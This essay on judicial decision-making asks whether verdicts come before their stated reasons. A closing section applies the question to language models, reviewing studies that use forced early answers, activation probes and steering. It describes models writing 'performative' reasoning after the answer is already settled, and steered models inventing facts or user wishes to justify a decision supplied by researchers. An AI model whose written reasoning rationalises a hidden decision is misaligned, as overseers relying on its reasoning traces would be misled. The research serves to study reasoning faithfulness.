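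Unlike a valid syllogism, an argument of this kind can fail when we add premises. The argument for closing the stall can fail when the judge adds another aim, such as letting people earn a living, because a different order might serve both aims better. This seems closer to how lawyers argue, since much of what Ruth's lawyer does is raise considerations that Paul's lawyer left out.

Wellman supports his theory by comparing it to a grammar. A linguist collects native speakers' judgments about which sentences are correct and looks for rules that would explain them. Similarly, Wellman says, a theory of judicial justification should explain which arguments lawyers accept and which they reject. Lawyers often disagree, but they also argue about their disagreements, which he takes as a sign that they assume shared standards. They probably do, but they could be mistaken. The comparison also makes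 the legal profession's reactions the test of the theory, and a realist would want to know whether lawyers' reactions to an opinion depend on whether they like the verdict.

Wellman and Wasserstrom disagree less than they seem to, because defending a rule by its consequences is already reasoning from ends to means. They differ over whether the judge must then derive the verdict from a rule that serves her aims or may reason from those aims directly to the verdict. A rule makes it easier for the next baker to see what to expect, while deciding without one lets the judge fit the order to the dispute. Wellman also uses his theory to challenge Dworkin's view that every legal dispute must have a right answer. For example, if closing Ruth's stall and making her pay Paul a share of the takings would each protect what he bought, practical reasoning could support either order.

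## Whether giving reasons can change the verdict

Legal reasons may influence who wins even if the hunch theory is right that they come after the verdict. Wasserstrom's argument doesn't rule this out either, since it holds whether or not the reasons helped produce the verdict. A judge who has followed a rule for years may have hunches that fit the rule before she consciously thinks of it. And a judge who tries to write an opinion for the side she favours may find that she can't, and change her mind.

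### Following a rule without thinking about it

In *The Concept of Law*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) thought that some sceptics about legal rules confuse whether a person accepts a rule and acts on it with what went through her mind before she acted. A chess player moving a piece or a driver stopping at a red light is following a rule, usually without thinking about it. A baby who happens to push a chess piece to a permitted square is not following a rule.

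Hart locates the difference in the circumstances surrounding the action. If someone challenges the chess player's move, she is disposed to defend it by citing the rule. She has kept to the rule before and continues to do so, and she criticises herself and others for breaking it. If asked just before the move what she ought to do and why, she would honestly have cited the rule.

The same can happen in court. Under German law, a court must presume that a marriage has broken down if the spouses have lived apart for a year and both want a divorce. In *An intuitive approach to hard cases*, Zygmunt (2020) uses this rule as an example and claims that all legal judgments rest on intuition. Even if he is right, a judge who has granted hundreds of divorces may see the answer as soon as she opens the file and still be applying the rule, because she would have hesitated if the couple had separated last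 month.

If Ruth's judge feels at once that Paul should win, we need to look at the judge's past conduct to tell whether the rule about sellers helped produce her hunch. It probably did if she has enforced promises like Ruth's against sellers she felt sorry for, and has criticised a colleague who excused one. If she showed no interest in the rule until it suited her, she probably chose it after the hunch. Her readiness to cite it now is weak evidence, because she would cite it in either case. The most useful evidence comes from past cases in which the rule favoured one side and her sympathies favoured the other.

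Hart conceded that judges might always decide by hunch and then pick a rule from a catalogue as "window dressing", and that any test for this can go wrong. He still thought it clear that most decisions are like the chess player's moves, but he offered no evidence about actual judges. Most of the US Supreme Court dissenters in Spaeth and Segal's study apparently never became disposed to follow the precedents they had opposed, which is evidence against Hart's claim for that court. His claim is much more plausible for courts that handle hundreds of routine divorces.

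It is also more plausible for clear rules than for vague ones, as Hart's own theory implies. He said that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly cover some things and leave others uncertain. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers buses and motorcycles, but it may or may not cover an electric toy car. The people who made the rule never thought about toy cars, so they never decided whether children's fun was worth some loss of quiet. Whoever applies the rule has to make that choice. It need not be arbitrary, since it can depend on how closely the toy resembles a bus in the respects that matter, but the rule alone doesn't determine it.

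The phrase "open a bakery" has the same problem. Ruth's judge may be sincerely disposed to hold sellers to their promises and have no settled view about market stalls. Her disposition would then explain why she takes the promise seriously, but not why she thinks a stall breaks it. Hutcheson used hunches only for cases like this, so Hart's reply works best in cases where Hutcheson didn't claim to need one.

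### Testing an idea can produce a new one

The philosopher Martin Golding defended the separation between reaching and justifying a verdict, and applied it to the realists' account of judging in *Discovery and Justification in Science and Law* (1984). Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008) explains that, in Golding's view, an opinion does for a verdict what an experiment does for a hypothesis. Where Wasserstrom used the example of a vaccine, Golding used the benzene ring, which the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of while he dozed by a fire and saw the flames twist like snakes. Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons she gave, but he thought her sincerity had no bearing on whether those reasons justified the verdict.

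Anderson objects that this makes the two activities look more separate than they are, because the standards people use to test an answer also help them find one. In an example he takes from Karl Popper, someone finds a dead rat and wants to know why it died. She is looking for a general law and a particular fact from which the death would follow. "It ate poison" isn't enough by itself, so she looks for a law about how much poison kills a rat and how fast, and then for evidence that this rat ate that much. She uses the syllogism to guide her search, even though she started from its conclusion.

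A judge who starts with "Paul should win" can search in the same way for a rule and a set of facts. She knows the rule will have to fit the rest of the law, so she won't spend time on rules that plainly conflict with it. This requirement can also suggest answers. After the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, for example, English courts had to decide whether parents who saw the disaster on television could recover damages for nervous shock. Earlier cases had allowed claims by parents who were within sight and hearing of an accident or came upon its immediate aftermath, and the judges compared watching on television with each of these situations.

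In a 1996 book, which Silveira quotes, Anderson went further and argued that testing an idea is a kind of discovery. He drew on the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, who studied how people solve problems by asking questions and having insights. A judge asks what she should do and has an insight about a possible answer. She then asks whether she should really do it, and she needs another insight to see whether her reasons are sufficient. Anderson considered calling the first stage "discovery" and the second "justification", but decided this would hide how creative testing is.

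Suppose Ruth's judge is inclined to hold that a seller may not sell bread at all. To test this rule, she has to come up with other people it would affect. She thinks of a seller who moves to the far end of the county and supplies a hotel there. Stopping him would not help the buyer, so she narrows the rule to forbid only selling the same goods to the same customers. She might never have thought of this narrower rule without the test, and it could change who wins if Ruth's customers are tourists who never shopped at Paul's bakery.

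Anderson is right that we can't divide a judge's work into a creative period followed by a critical one. This doesn't refute Wasserstrom, who also thought that the method of justification can guide the search for a verdict. But Anderson's argument does count against anyone who infers from Wasserstrom's distinction between reaching and justifying a verdict that judges consider legal reasons only after the verdict is settled.

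Silveira tries to prevent this confusion by dividing each side of the distinction into reasons, acts and processes. Applied to Ruth's case, his scheme looks roughly like this:

| | Discovery | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | What moves the judge, such as sympathy for Paul or the butcher's case | The arguments she offers for the verdict, such as the butcher's case |
| Acts | Suddenly seeing that the stall is like the van | Writing or speaking the reasons |
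| Processes | Organising questions, ideas and tests until she decides | Searching for arguments that others should accept |

Reaching a verdict and justifying it are different acts, since having an idea is not the same as writing it down. The reasons involved may overlap, and the butcher's case can both lead a judge to a verdict and appear in her justification of it. The two processes can also run at the same time. In Silveira's view, a judge who must give public reasons has not finished deciding until she has found some that are good enough to publish.

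In his best example, which is not about courts, John's wife invites him to a party, and he wants to stay at home because he feels lazy. He tells her that they are short of money and should save the cost of a babysitter. This may be true, but his motive was laziness. However, John may have decided to stay at home only once he had thought of the babysitter. In that case, he would have gone if he had found no respectable excuse.

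The excuse is close to what Frank called a rationalisation, yet it affected what John did. A legal argument can affect a verdict in the same way. Ruth's judge may want to rule for Paul because she likes him, but do so only because the butcher's case lets her. The realists would be right about her motive, but a lawyer who said Paul won because of the butcher's case would also be right in an important sense. How much the law restrains such a judge depends on how easily she could also find an excuse for ruling against him.

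Silveira also claims that a careful search makes a verdict better justified even if it doesn't change the result. He discusses an arbitrator who had to decide which of two insurers should pay a woman injured while opening the boot of her parked car. The answer depended on whether she was an "occupant" of the car. The arbitrator compared the insurance statute with a related agreement that mentioned pedestrians, looked in legal reference works and the *Concise Oxford Dictionary*, read earlier cases, and checked how other Canadian provinces defined the word. He concluded that she was not an occupant.

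Silveira's claim has some merit, since an arbitrator who had guessed the same answer would have been less entitled to rely on it. But the search helps the parties only if it could have ended differently. If the arbitrator had decided against one insurer in advance and would have kept looking until he found a dictionary that supported him, the long list of sources would make his decision look better without making it more reliable.

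### Opinions that won't write

Judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they have settled on a result but cannot produce an acceptable argument for it. Oldfather collects several accounts of this. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1981 that most judges had at some point read the lawyers' arguments and the record, decided to affirm or reverse, and then found while writing the opinion that they couldn't reach that result in acceptable professional form. Roger Traynor, a judge on California's highest court, wrote in 1957 that he knew no better test of a solution than putting it in writing, and that a judge's tentative views often fail this test.

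When the judge writes her opinion, she may reread the authorities she remembered as helping Paul and find that they help Ruth, or she may find a gap in an argument that felt complete. Oldfather cites psychologists who study writing to explain why people miss such gaps when they only think an argument through. A half-formed thought can seem clear to the person who has it, but a reader has only the words. The writer also doesn't have to hold a written argument in memory, so she can give more attention to checking it.

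Oldfather borrows a distinction between "knowledge telling" and "knowledge transforming" from the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. Inexperienced writers mostly write down what they already know, while experienced writers rework their beliefs as they try to express them and may finish with different ones. Hutcheson's account of his patent opinion sounds more like telling, since he already had the verdict and was looking for words to support it, but Traynor's account sounds more like transforming.

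These reports are better evidence than most of what judges have written about hunches, because they describe a failure that a judge could hardly miss. Hutcheson mentioned only discomfort when no legal category fits, whereas Rubin described a result that judges had to give up. Still, nobody can tell from such reports how often judges abandon a verdict, because they discard the failed draft and the published opinion normally doesn't mention it. Judges may also remember the rare verdict they abandoned more vividly than the many they justified easily.

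Oldfather says that writing changes the grounds of a decision more often than it changes the winner. He criticizes Wasserstrom and Golding for treating the decision as the choice of who wins, when everyone except the parties cares mainly about why. A court might rule for a driver because he was careful, or because the person he hit was careless too. The driver wins either way, but the next driver needs to know the court's reason. Oldfather thinks a decision narrows gradually, from "the defendant wins" to a reason and then to support for that reason, and isn't complete until the justification is. He makes an exception for easy cases, where the judge knows the law and simply applies it.

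That seems right about the law that courts make, but it partly sidesteps the question of whether giving reasons can change the verdict. Ruth would not be comforted to hear that the judge had thought hard about which reason to give for closing her stall. Evidence that writing improves the stated rule also doesn't show that it often changes who wins.

Many judges also do less of their own writing than these accounts suggest. The federal appeals courts received 60,661 cases in 2003, up from 3,899 in 1960. They now decide some appeals with a brief order or no opinion, and most judges are more likely to edit a draft by a law clerk, a young lawyer who assists them, than to write the first version. Richard Posner, whom Oldfather quotes, thought that the benefit of writing "is lost to the judge who does not write". Posner (2013) repeated that writing opinions can't be separated from making decisions.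 A clerk who can't write a convincing opinion for the judge's result can tell the judge so, but a clerk whose job is to support that result may also try harder to justify it than the judge would have.

Writing out reasons may sometimes make a decision worse. Psychologists call it "verbal overshadowing" when putting a judgment into words lowers its quality. Oldfather thinks this could affect judges when they must assess a complicated set of facts and can't fully say what they are responding to, though he warns against reading too much into laboratory tasks that have little to do with law. If he is right, Ruth's judge might do better to write out her reasoning about the word "bakery" than her reasons for trusting Paul's cousin. A written explanation would then help least with the facts, which Frank thought most uncertain.

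### Votes that change before publication

US Supreme Court justices vote both before and after opinions are written, so the two votes can be compared. *Voting Fluidity and the Attitudinal Model of Supreme Court Decision Making* explains that the justices first vote in a secret conference after oral argument, before anyone is assigned to write the majority opinion. They cast their final votes when they hand down the opinions they have written or joined. Political scientists call changes between these votes fluidity.

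The attitudinal model has trouble explaining fluidity. A justice's political values and the facts of the case are presumably the same in June as they were in March, so if they explain her vote, it is hard to see why it would change. She may have changed her mind because she couldn't write a convincing opinion for her original vote, or because a colleague's draft dissent was better than she expected.

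In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) tested several explanations for why justices changed their votes between 1969 and 1985, when Warren Burger was chief justice. These included strategy about policy, uncertainty about the issues, other pressures within the Court, and the chief justice's wish to protect his powers. They used logistic regression to estimate how different factors affected the probability that a justice would change her vote. They see such changes as particularly clear evidence that justices act strategically.

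A justice can change his vote without changing his mind. When the chief justice is in the majority at conference, he chooses who writes the opinion. If he expects to lose, he can vote with the winners, assign the opinion to the one whose view is closest to his own, and decide later whether to join it. People accused Chief Justice Burger of voting this way. If a chief justice who does this later switches sides, his final vote might be the sincere one, and we could not infer from the switch that an argument had persuaded him. An associate justice might similarly join a majority she disagrees with in return for softer wording.

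A justice who was unsure at conference and settled her view after reading the drafts is a better example of reasons changing a verdict. But something other than the drafts may have settled it. Meinke and Scott, in *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change*, argue that continuing justices should change their votes more often in the term after a new colleague arrives, because they are less sure what to expect from one another. They may learn from the newcomer's arguments or merely adjust to a new balance of power. Changes of vote prove that the conference doesn't fix the result, but we can't learn how many were due to legal reasons by counting them. We would also want to know how the same justices would have voted in the end if nobody had written anything.

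### Reasons that move towards the verdict

The legal scholar Dan Simon thinks that a judge's verdict and her assessment of the legal arguments both change as she deliberates, whereas most of these accounts assume that her assessment stays fixed while she checks her verdict against the arguments. On his theory, called coherence-based reasoning, a hard case starts out with good points on each side. As the judge thinks about it, the points that support the side she is leaning towards come to look stronger and the others weaker, which makes her lean further. By the end, the verdict seems obvious, and she may not realise that the case ever looked close.

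Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak tested this on students in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). The students first rated their agreement with general statements, including one about whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Later they read about a company suing an investor over a critical message he had posted on such a board. After reading arguments for both sides, they chose a winner and rated the same statements again. The first ratings were largely unrelated to one another, but the second ratings fit the verdict each student had chosen. Students who favoured the investor, for example, had moved towards his position on many of the disputed points. In a further experiment, the ratings had already begun to shift when students were only leaning towards a verdict.

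This is closer to Dewey's idea that premises and conclusion take shape together, and fits neither a hunch followed by reasons nor reasons followed by a verdict. It also suggests that "it won't write" may be a weaker safeguard than judges think. If Ruth's judge starts to favour Paul, the barber's case may seem less relevant to her each day, and by the time she writes, she may no longer see the gap that would have stopped her. The students in Simon's experiment were not judges, though, and they did not have to publish an argument that the losing side's lawyer would attack. The experiment makes it likely that judges adjust their premises, but it does not show how far training or an opponent would limit the adjustment.

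Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave about 250 Florida trial judges a test of three puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly, and reported the results in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. On average, the judges solved slightly more than one of the three puzzles, and about a third solved none.

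Guthrie and his colleagues concluded that judges usually begin with an intuition and only sometimes overrule it by deliberating. The test is good evidence that legal training and experience as a judge don't stop people from accepting a quick answer. It is weaker evidence about verdicts, because a judge who rushes through a puzzle at a conference may be careful with a case that could ruin someone. The judges also weren't asked to write out their reasons, so the test can't show whether doing so would have helped.

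Giving reasons exposes a mistake only if the mistaken answer is difficult to defend. It probably would have helped with the bat-and-ball problem, because anyone who tries to justify ten cents has to write that the bat costs $1.10 and that the two together cost $1.20, which contradicts the question. It would help less with whether a market stall is a bakery, since someone could write a justification for either answer.

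### How much a finished opinion proves

We can put some invented numbers on this. Suppose that in cases like Ruth's exactly one verdict is right, and that the judge's first view has a 0.6 chance of being the right one. If it is right, she can write a passable opinion for it with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, she is a good enough lawyer to write a passable opinion anyway with probability 0.85. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the verdict is right once we have seen a passable opinion is

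$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.57}{0.91} \approx 0.63.$$

The opinion has raised our confidence by only about three percentage points. Now suppose that wrong verdicts are much harder to defend, so that the 0.85 falls to 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.57/0.65, or about 0.88. The opinion might be word for word the same in both situations. For a thousand cases, the numbers are:

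| Chance of writing a passable opinion for a wrong verdict | Right verdicts with an opinion | Wrong verdicts with an opinion | Share of verdicts with an opinion that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 570 | 340 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 570 | 80 | 88% |

On the same numbers, writing could improve the verdicts much more when wrong ones are hard to defend. Suppose the judge switches sides whenever she can't write an opinion justifying her verdict. If wrong verdicts are easy to defend, she switches in 90 cases out of a thousand, giving up 30 right verdicts and correcting 60 wrong ones, so the total number of right verdicts rises from 600 to 630. If wrong verdicts are hard to defend, she switches in 350 cases, giving up the same 30 and correcting 320, so the total rises to 890. In both situations she is right to take a failed draft seriously, since most of the verdicts she can't justify are wrong,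 but she will seldom have a failed draft when wrong verdicts are easy to defend.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real judges. The calculation also assumes that there is a right verdict, and if good reasons support both sides of Ruth's case, a passable opinion doesn't help us choose between them. Still, the example shows that an opinion is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that a wrong verdict is hard to defend. A reader who admires an opinion should therefore ask whether the same judge could have written an equally good one for the other side.

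In many courts, a judge could often write an opinion for either side. Patricia Wald, in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), drew on her years as a federal appeals judge in Washington to ask why judges write opinions instead of simply decreeing results. She observed, in a point Oldfather cites, that a court may have two ways of stating what is supposed to be the same legal standard, one for when a party is going to win and another for when that party is going to lose. A judge can use whichever version supports her result, and if Simon is right, she may come to believe sincerely that it is the natural one.

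Other features of a court make a wrong verdict harder to defend. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose work Neil Duxbury discusses in *A Companion to Philosophy of Law and Legal Theory* (2010), thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Ruth's lawyer will have put the barber's case in front of the judge. An opinion for Paul that ignores the barber's case is easy to write, but it should barely change anyone's mind about who ought to have won. It is harder to explain why a baker who was paid for her business should have less freedom to compete than a barber who only quit his job, and an opinion that does so gives Ruth a better reason to think she was in the wrong.

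## When a language model's verdict forms

The hunch theory's claim that the verdict comes before the reasons is much easier to test on language models than on judges. People had to rely on Hutcheson's own account of when his verdicts came to him. With a language model, researchers can stop the reasoning trace after any sentence and make the model answer at once, or look for signs of the answer in its internal computation before it has written anything. In the experiments so far, models often have a stable answer to an easy question before they write any reasoning, while their answers to harder questions more often change as they reason.

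### What order the text comes in

A model writes from beginning to end, so a passage can influence only the text after it. The model may answer a question about Ruth's stall in any of three orders:

| Output order | Text that could have helped to cause the verdict | Text that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reasons | Only the user's message | The reasons |
| Reasons, then verdict | The user's message and the reasons | None |
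| Reasoning trace, then verdict, then polished explanation | The user's message and the trace | The explanation |

In the third order, the model writes its explanation with both the trace and the verdict as input. The explanation may therefore summarise the trace accurately, but it comes too late to affect the verdict.

Users often can't tell whether a model wrote out its reasoning before or after its verdict. Many chat products hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary, so "Paul wins", followed by reasons, could be the whole output or the end of a much longer one. Researchers who study when a verdict forms want to know whether the text before it affected it.

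### Stopping the trace early

The simplest method is to force an answer partway through. Researchers first let the model write its whole trace. Then they cut the trace after the first sentence, add the marker that normally ends a trace, and start the answer for the model with words such as "The winner is". They record the model's answer, and repeat this after every later sentence and once with no trace at all. For Ruth's case, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

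| Step | Sentence just added to the trace | Forced answer | Probability of "Paul" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Ruth | 0.30 |
| 1 | Ruth sold the business and promised not to open a bakery. | Paul | 0.55 |
| 2 | But a market stall is not premises. | Ruth | 0.40 |
| 3 | The butcher sold from a van, and he lost. | Paul | 0.60 |
| 4 | The barber won, but he was only an employee. | Paul | 0.65 |
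| 5 | Ruth is selling to the customers Paul paid for. | Paul | 0.95 |

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, give a formula for the last change of answer. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after step $i$ and the trace has $n$ steps, then

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : 0 \le i < n,\ A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}.$$

The commitment point is step $t^*+1$, after which the answer no longer changes. In the example, the answer last changes between steps 2 and 3, so $t^*=2$ and the commitment point is step 3. If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is $-1$ by convention, so the commitment point is step 0, before the trace begins.

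A language model can have an answer available before that answer is stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer if asked at a given point from whether the answer stays correct at every later point. In the example, "Paul" is available at step 1, but the model goes back to "Ruth" at step 2. The study also excluded replies in which the model kept calculating when it was supposed to answer, because the extra calculation would make answers seem available earlier than they are.

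The commitment point is where the model's verdict stopped changing, but later text might still have changed it. The sentence about the barber comes after the commitment point and doesn't change the winner. But if the barber had sold a business, as Ruth did, the model might have switched back to her at that step. Text after the commitment point can therefore be a real test that the verdict passed, like Hutcheson's rerunning of a collision in his head, or it can be padding, and we can't tell which from its position alone.

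### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues applied this method to several open models, which anyone can download and run. Their main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Averaged over all their tasks, its answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The results varied widely by task. The researchers ignored brief flips, in which the model changed its answer for a sentence or so and then changed it back. By this measure, Qwen3-4B kept its first answer throughout in 98.8% of software tool choices, 67.0% of multiple-choice questions and 63.0% of tasks that required writing a search query, but only 23.5% of mathematics problems with a numerical answer. "Decide early and explain later" therefore describes how this model chooses a tool, but is a poor description of how it does mathematics.

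A reasoning trace can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. In an experiment on saving computation, stopping Qwen3-4B as early as possible reduced its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 points on the mathematics problems. Most of the multiple-choice answers were the same with or without the trace, but the trace corrected many of the others. Similarly, if writing opinions changed a judge's mind in only one case in seven, she would still have a good reason to write them all, provided the changes were usually improvements.

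Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead looked for the sentence after which the model's confidence rose most. In the example, that is step 5, although "Paul" had been the answer since step 3. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically more than four times as large as the next largest, and it came after 43% to 68% of the trace, depending on the task. In gemma-4-26B, another open model, it often came after only 13% to 23%. The study left out questions that a model could answer correctly with no trace, so these figures don't show how often the answer comes before any reasoning.

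To test whether the later text affected the answer, they altered numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the part up to the jump and removed the rest, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That seems too strong, because when they changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. A model may abandon a correct answer when a recheck of its calculation comes out wrong, as we would expect if the recheck affected the answer.

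The model's sudden jump in confidence is somewhat like Hutcheson's flash. But Hutcheson prepared for the flash by reading and brooding, while the model's preparation includes written reasoning, and damaging that reasoning often changes the answer. The early part of a trace is more like Hutcheson's brooding than his written opinion, if it resembles anything in his account.

### Reading the answer from the model's activations

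A forced answer shows the answer a model would give if it had to respond at that point. Researchers can also look for the answer without interrupting the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next token from them. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the activations alone.

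Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a very simple probe. They gave five small open models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded the activations $x$ just before the models started reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

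$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

For a new question, the probe measures how closely $x$ points in the direction $w$, and a closer match means the answer is more likely to be "yes". Cox and colleagues evaluated the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The probes scored at least 0.98 for every model on the tasks of spotting anachronisms (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima) and judging whether an action is socially acceptable. They scored 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Written reasoning also tended to help most on the puzzles. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved 65.4% of them without reasoning and 89.6% with it. Models presumably work out many of these answers during the reasoning, so there is less for a probe to find beforehand.

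These models had learned to follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning traces. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two models with such training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On two sets of test questions, probes applied before the first word of the trace scored above 0.9 for both models. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the trace over 80% of the time. Where they differed, the model may have changed its decision or the probe may have made a mistake.

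A probe may accurately predict the model's answer at this point even if the model has not yet decided. The statistical model in the Supreme Court forecasting contest made its predictions before the justices heard argument, let alone voted, and was usually right. Similarly, if a user asks for a song and the only tool available changes the volume, a probe could predict "no tool" from signs of the mismatch, even if the language model has not yet drawn any conclusion from it. Cox and colleagues take a similar view. They think their probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, which settle the answer to a particular question once the model applies them. On that reading, the model has represented what matters about the question before it starts to explain, much as an experienced judge might notice it before writing an opinion.

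### Easy questions and hard ones

The largest models in these studies are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and GPT-OSS 120B. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting their answers partway through a trace: using a probe, forcing an answer, and having another language model read the trace so far and report whether it had indicated a final answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the model reading the trace can find it, the model being studied is writing as though the question were open when its activations already point to one option, which Boppana and colleagues call "performative" reasoning.

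They found a lot of it on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects that mostly require recall. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only gradually. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved over the trace. The researchers measured how much faster the reader improved than the probe, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a noticeable gap remained even on the hard questions.

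"Performative" suggests that the model is putting on a show, but these measurements can't establish that. A student who knows the answer to an easy exam question may still write out the steps because the examiner wants them. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write traces because they help with hard problems, and it may write them for easy ones out of something like habit.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at places in a trace where the model backtracks or says it has realised something. These occurred almost exclusively in answers where the probe showed a large shift at some point, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues, however, often found hedging after the jump in confidence, when it had little effect on the answer. Both results can be right, because a question the model finds difficult may produce more hedging throughout the trace, including after the model has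 settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they checked whether the hedging and the shifts happened at the same time.

The difference between easy and hard questions fits Hutcheson's account better than Frank's, because only Hutcheson treated plain and difficult cases differently. A model that recalls the answer to an exam question before writing a word resembles Hutcheson deciding a plain case. On a hard science question, the model tends to reach an answer only after much reasoning, so "verdict first, reasons afterwards" describes its behaviour on easy questions, where that pattern is least interesting.

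### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe can be accurate even if the model makes no use of what the probe detects. To test for this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which they call steering. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions unrelated to $w$. Pushing along $w$ changed the answer more often in every case, so the probe had found something that affects the answer rather than something that merely correlates with it.

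The reasoning changed as well. One model normally recognised that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. But in a sample of 200 changed answers, 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so some of the changes may have come from general damage to the model's reasoning.

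Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two language models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test questions and whether it pushed towards or away from the call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play songs. When steered, it still noted in its reasoning trace that the tool was for volume, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. On one set of questions where steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards using a tool, they agreed on how to classify 58 reversed decisions, and in 53 of these the trace contained invented facts, settings or user wishes.

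This looks like rationalisation in Frank's sense. It shows that models can rationalise a conclusion that researchers supply, but not how often they rationalise their own, as Frank's judges did. Both studies also steered their models throughout the trace and the answer. It is as if someone had whispered "Paul" to Ruth's judge at every word she wrote, including the last one. If she then ruled for Paul, we would learn that whispering can influence her verdict, but little about what she thought before she started writing.

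Cox and colleagues also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which does have special training in reasoning. Their probes were much less accurate on it, except for anachronisms, and steering hardly changed its answers. They suggest that such models settle their answers mostly during the reasoning trace. That may be true, but Esakkiraja and colleagues could often easily steer the two reasoning models they tried. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of those experiments because they thought its internal design called for another technique, so Cox and colleagues' steering may have had little effect because their method didn't suit the model.

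### When a readable answer is not a decision

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon point out another way a probe can mislead. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. So if the model is about to mention Ruth in its trace, a probe might find "Ruth" in the activations even if the model will end up deciding for Paul. A researcher who checks only for the final answer can't tell whether the probe has found a decision or the next word.

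They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They chose points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet mentioned the right one, and kept only runs in which the model finally answered correctly. There, they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, and 85.7% of the time one token before.

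Han and colleagues then reported the opposite result. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that could use the whole trace so far, and the probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the option about to appear. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe was already about 40 percentage points better than a simple baseline at predicting the final answer. They can't say why the two results differ, because they changed the model, task and probe together, and their attempt to change one at a time failed when some of the probes didn't learn. Their steering experiment also didn't change the final answer in any of 400 attempts, even when they applied the steering right where the model gave its answer.

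Their objection is most serious for probes in the middle of a trace. It is less serious for Cox and colleagues and for Esakkiraja and colleagues, who took readings before the trace began, when the next word was normally the start of an explanation and not an answer. It doesn't apply directly to forced answers, which need no probe. But with all of these methods, an answer can be readable before it is settled.

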